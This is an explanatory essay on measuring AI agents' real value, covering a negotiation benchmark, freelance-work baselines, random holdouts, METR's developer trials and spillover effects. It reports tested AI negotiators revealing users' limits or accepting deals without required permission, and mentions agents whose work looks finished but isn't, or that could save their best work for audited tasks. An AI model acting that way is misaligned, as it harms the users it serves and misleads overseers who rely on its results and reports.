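Negotiations are harder to repeat than data analysis because the other side may behave differently the second time. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) solves this by using a program as the opponent. Its test suite, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for a simulated person over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. The program starts with a poor offer and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its limit each time the agent refuses. It makes larger concessions if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt. Every agent faces the same rules, so apart from randomness in the agents' replies, any difference in results must come from the agents themselves.

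Liu measures how much of the available gain an agent captures:

share of gain = (value agreed − person's limit) / (best obtainable value − person's limit)

If someone won't sell a bike for less than $50, and a perfect agent could get $90, a sale at $62 captures 30% of the possible gain.

As a reference, Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that shares harmless evidence, reveals nothing private and asks permission when it needs to. It reached the right outcome without breaching any duty to its user in 92% of scenarios, and captured 70% of the gain on average. Liu then added one sentence that told the opponent the user's limit. The agent's share of the gain fell to zero, because the opponent is programmed to offer exactly the limit once it is disclosed. Because nothing else had changed, Liu could attribute the entire loss to that sentence, which is almost never possible with such precision in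 a real negotiation.

The 17 AI models that Liu tested succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios, and the best of them captured 32% of the gain. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, for example by revealing the limit or accepting an offer without the required permission. A user told only that the agent had closed the deal would not know how much of the gain it captured or whether it had breached a duty.

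The results depend on an opponent that exploits a limit it knows about. Liu notes that current AI negotiators often fail to do this, so disclosing a limit may do less harm in practice than it did here. The reference agent also had an advantage, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios label sensitive documents. The models tested were all fairly small, publicly downloadable ones with their reasoning turned off or set low, and the strongest agents might come much closer to 92%. A firm that wrote its own scripted seller would need to keep the script private, since a developer who had it could train an agent to beat only that seller.

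### Comparison with paid professionals

Many firms would otherwise pay a person to do the work they give an AI agent. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such people as its baseline. It consists of real freelance projects, such as design and data work, that professionals had already completed. Evaluators judge whether a client would find an agent's work on the same brief at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models.

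This baseline has real advantages. The professional's work existed before the agent started, the agent can't influence it, and someone had thought it worth paying for. But a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that a firm would gain on 41.3% of projects and lose on the rest. Suppose a professional charges $600, while the agent costs $20 and a manager spends $60 worth of time checking its work. If the firm hires the professional whenever the agent's work isn't good enough, the average cost per project is

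20 + 60 + (1 − success rate) × 600

At a success rate of 41.3%, the expected cost is $432, so using the agent saves $168 even though it usually fails. At 2.5%, the expected cost is $665, and the firm would do better without the agent. The agent breaks even at a success rate of about 13%. These figures assume that the manager can tell good work from bad, but many agents are good at producing work that looks finished.

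### When a second attempt misleads or isn't possible

Another agent's result is a baseline that the first agent can't affect, but two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. Models from different developers are also trained on much the same text, and the agents may use the same search engine, so both could miss a local dealer with a lower price. A person with experience in the trade is a better check, and a firm can afford to have one repeat a few of the tasks.

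Rerunning a task can also change it. A supplier who has just refused one agent a discount may be more or less willing to give one to the next. A firm can't send an angry customer the same apology twice, and if it wants one printer, it doesn't want to pay for two. The second agent could collect quotes without buying, but this works better for posted prices than for negotiated ones, because a seller who senses that nobody is going to buy has no reason to make a final offer.

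Where reruns are possible, a firm can repeat a sample of tasks rather than all of them. After the agent has finished, the firm could pick one task in twenty at random and have someone else do it from the original instructions. If the agent can't predict which tasks the firm will repeat, it can't save its best work for them.

### What advertisers learned by switching ads off

Withholding the agent avoids the need to repeat any single task. The firm sends a random share of its tasks elsewhere and compares averages:

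average contribution = average outcome of tasks given to the agent − average outcome of the holdout

Because the firm chooses the holdout at random, the two groups should be equally difficult on average, even in ways nobody has recorded. An agent gains nothing by recognizing which password problems will go away without help, since these are just as common in the holdout. This protection holds only if the firm counts every task it assigned to the agent, including those the agent handed back, closed as duplicates or never finished.

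Advertisers have used holdouts for years because they face a similar problem. An ad network can list everyone who clicked on an ad and then bought something, but some of those people would have bought anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay began switching off its search ads, it first stopped paying for those shown to people who searched for "eBay" on two search engines. The unpaid links just below captured 99.5% of the lost clicks.

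eBay then switched off its other Google ads in a random selection of American media markets. An ordinary analysis of sales and spending had implied a return of over 4,100% on these ads. The experiment implied a return of −63%, meaning that each dollar eBay spent brought back only 37 cents. The ordinary analysis had gone so wrong because eBay's ads appeared most often when and where people were already looking for things to buy. The ads did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers whose behaviour they didn't change. A support agent's average contribution could similarly hide a large benefit for some customers and none for the rest.

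Comparing similar people or similar tickets, as fund analysts do when they match each share to a portfolio of similar ones, is a poor substitute for a random holdout whenever a holdout is feasible. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested statistical matching on 15 large advertising experiments at Facebook, where random holdouts had shown roughly how much each campaign increased purchases. Matching ignored the holdouts and used Facebook's detailed data on its users instead. In half of the studies, the estimated increase was wrong by a factor of three or more. Few firms know as much about their tickets as Facebook knows about its users.

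Experiments have a weakness of their own, which is that they may need enormous samples. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large advertising experiments and found that the margin of error on the return was typically over 100 percentage points wide. What people spend varies wildly for reasons unconnected with ads. The number of people an experiment needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

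2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The 2.8 gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In an example from Lewis and Rao, a campaign costs 14 cents per person, the firm keeps half of any extra sales as profit, and ordinary purchases have a standard deviation of $75. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per person and earns a 25% return if it raises them by 35 cents. Telling these two cases apart requires detecting a 7-cent difference, which takes about 18 million people in each group.

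### How many tickets a firm should withhold

A firm testing a support agent needs far fewer cases, provided it measures something less erratic than spending. Suppose staff resolve 60% of tickets, and the firm wants to find out whether its agent resolves 65%. It counts a ticket as resolved if the customer doesn't contact the firm about the same problem within a week by any route, and it applies this rule to both groups. The number of tickets then has to satisfy

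0.60 × 0.40 / tickets withheld + 0.65 × 0.35 / tickets given to the agent = (0.05 / 2.8)²

The firm can choose how large the holdout should be as a share of all tickets. At 1,000 tickets a week, its options include:

| Holdout's share | Total tickets needed | Tickets withheld | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,930 | 1,470 | 3 |
| 20% | 4,660 | 930 | 5 |
| 10% | 8,320 | 830 | 8 |
| 5% | 15,800 | 790 | 16 |

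A 20% holdout looks like a good choice here. It withholds far fewer tickets than an even split and adds only about two weeks. Going down to 5% withholds 140 fewer tickets but adds eleven weeks, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If the agent resolves 62% of tickets instead of 65%, an even split still needs about 18,600 tickets, or more than four months' worth. The firm might reasonably decide that a two-point gap doesn't matter. But it should then report that it can't detect a difference between the agent and its staff, not that they are equally good.

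A firm that tracks how much customers spend afterwards faces the same problem as Lewis and Rao, even though future spending is closer than repeat contacts to what the firm wants to know. A sensible compromise is to base the main decision on repeat contacts and check spending only for signs of a disaster.

The firm also has to decide what happens to withheld tickets. Sending them to staff compares the agent with staff, while giving customers only a link to the help pages shows how many problems would have gone away without further help. The firm could do both by using two holdouts, but each would need to be about as large as the original.

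### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

METR's trial of AI coding tools is a well-known example of random withholding, and its history shows that such trials can become harder to run. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, most taking an hour or two. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

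The order of these steps mattered. In some earlier studies, researchers had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before the coin flip, so nobody could split one task into three because AI had made that easy. They then compared how long the tasks took:

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

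Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers had firsthand knowledge of how long they spent working with AI, but still misjudged how long the same work would have taken without it. A model that estimates its own time savings might make the same mistake.

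The result applied to a narrow group of developers who knew their projects extremely well, worked to strict project standards, and used tools from early 2025. The margin of error was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had reported the opposite from a trial at Google, where 96 engineers all did the same assigned task and AI cut the time by about 21%, though that estimate was also imprecise. Both findings could easily be right, since AI may help more on an unfamiliar assignment than on a project someone has maintained for years.

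METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported signs of a speedup but warned that the data had become unreliable. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

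The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to give up AI on half their tasks. Some refused to take part, and according to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the reluctance.

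Holding back a few tasks can badly distort the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If she submits only the eight small ones, the measured saving will be 10%, even in a perfectly run trial. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it provides no information about tasks that never entered the trial.

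After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than the estimates suggest, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, examines how much the missing developers and tasks might matter. The overall estimate was a speedup of about 6%. Estimates ranged from about 5% to 25% depending on the kind of task and developer, and a scenario that allowed for missing tasks and developers gave about 20%. That scenario deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup, so 20% isn't a best guess. The actual speedup could still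 be larger, because no reanalysis can recover the 20-hour tasks that developers withheld.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours to make the same program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

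This design prevents people from choosing tasks to suit themselves, but its baseline is a different agent instead of no agent, so the pilot can't show how much AI helps in total. The pilot also covers only one task, which has an exact score, and AI agents tend to be good at tasks like that. Many firms may still end up with designs like this one, because once nobody on the staff is willing to work without AI, last year's model may be the only baseline left.

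Dependence on AI also changes what a holdout measures. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has relied on AI for a year may be slower without it than before they started using it. Withholding it at that point measures what they would lose by giving it up, which could be considerably more than they gained by adopting it. A firm that wants to measure the gain should run its holdout early, while people still remember how to do the work without AI.

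### When the agent affects the holdout

A holdout is a fair baseline only if the agent has no effect on the withheld tasks. Economists call such effects *spillovers*. Suppose that a firm's overworked staff resolved 60% of all tickets before it had an agent. The firm now gives half of its tickets to an agent, which resolves 65% of them. The staff have more time for the other half and resolve 66%. Comparing the two halves makes the agent look a point worse than the staff, but the firm's overall resolution rate has risen from 60% to 65.5%.

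Spillovers can also make an agent look better than it is. If it hands its hardest tickets back to the staff who handle the holdout, they have less time for the withheld tickets and resolve fewer of them. A random holdout can therefore fail the last of the five tests of independence (whether the agent's conduct can change the baseline), even if the firm does the random selection itself. A separate team for the withheld tickets would prevent this.

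In markets, one person's gain may be another's loss. Project Deal's estimates imply that replacing a Haiku seller with Opus raises the price by $2.68, and replacing a Haiku buyer with Opus lowers it by $2.45. If both sides upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents. Each employee had a good reason to want the stronger model, but the office as a whole gained nothing on price. A developer could truthfully advertise a benefit of over $2 per trade, even though that benefit would disappear if everyone bought the product.

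Software firms have a less obvious spillover, because someone has to review the code AI helps write. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared changes in each firm's work with those at firms that hadn't yet adopted the tools. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

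METR's trial counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including changes after a review, but not the reviewers' time. A firm that copied this measure could conclude that an agent saves ten hours a week when six of those hours have only shifted to other people. Chen and Stratton's approach captures such effects because it measures whole firms. But firms chose when to adopt AI, so the early adopters may already have been on a different trajectory, and the Facebook results are a reason to worry about that.

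A firm can avoid many spillovers by randomising larger units, for example by assigning each customer, rather than each ticket, to the agent or to staff, so that no customer can compare the two. Each ticket then provides less information, for the reason given earlier about counting distinct problems. If each customer sends five tickets and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the firm needs 2.2 times as many tickets, and the 20% holdout takes ten weeks instead of five.

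Assigning some customers to the agent would still free up staff time for the others. To measure that effect, the firm could flip a coin each week to decide whether the whole help desk uses the agent. Suppose the weekly success rate varies by about 3 points for other reasons, and the firm wants to detect the full 5.5-point improvement. The sample-size formula for two equal groups gives about five weeks with the agent and five without, but it slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, so twelve weeks in total would be safer. Having thousands of tickets each week barely helps, because the firm is comparing weeks, not tickets.

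### The cost of withholding

If an agent works, every task in the holdout has a worse or more expensive result than it would have had with the agent. In the support example, the 20% holdout leaves about 47 more problems unresolved (5% of 930). If a ticket also costs $10 more when staff handle it, the firm spends an extra $9,300. At 1,000 tickets a week, the agent is supposed to save about $520,000 a year in staff time, so it seems worthwhile to spend about 2% of that once to find out whether customers are better or worse off.

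A business with 20 tickets a week would need four and a half years to collect the same sample. A household would need even longer. Suppose the prices someone pays, relative to what is usual for each item, have a standard deviation of 15%, and a purchasing agent saves 3%. The household would need about 780 purchases, half of them without the agent, to detect that saving. At 50 purchases a year, that takes nearly 16 years.

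Withholding an agent can put people at risk. A hospital that strongly suspects an AI system catches dangerous drug interactions can't easily justify switching it off for a fifth of its patients. The best time to randomise is before anyone has such a suspicion, or while the hospital can't yet offer the system to everybody. If only half the wards can have it this month, a lottery is a fair way to choose them, and the other wards serve as a holdout without the hospital having to withhold the system from anyone else.

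Small users can also share the work. About 800 households could make one purchase each, half of them using the agent, and learn in a week what would take a single household 16 years. A developer has enough customers to arrange this but would also be choosing which results to publish. A consumer organisation could instead randomly assign its own members to the two groups and collect their receipts. It would need to account for what each member would otherwise have bought, because getting 3% off an unneeded printer doesn't save money.
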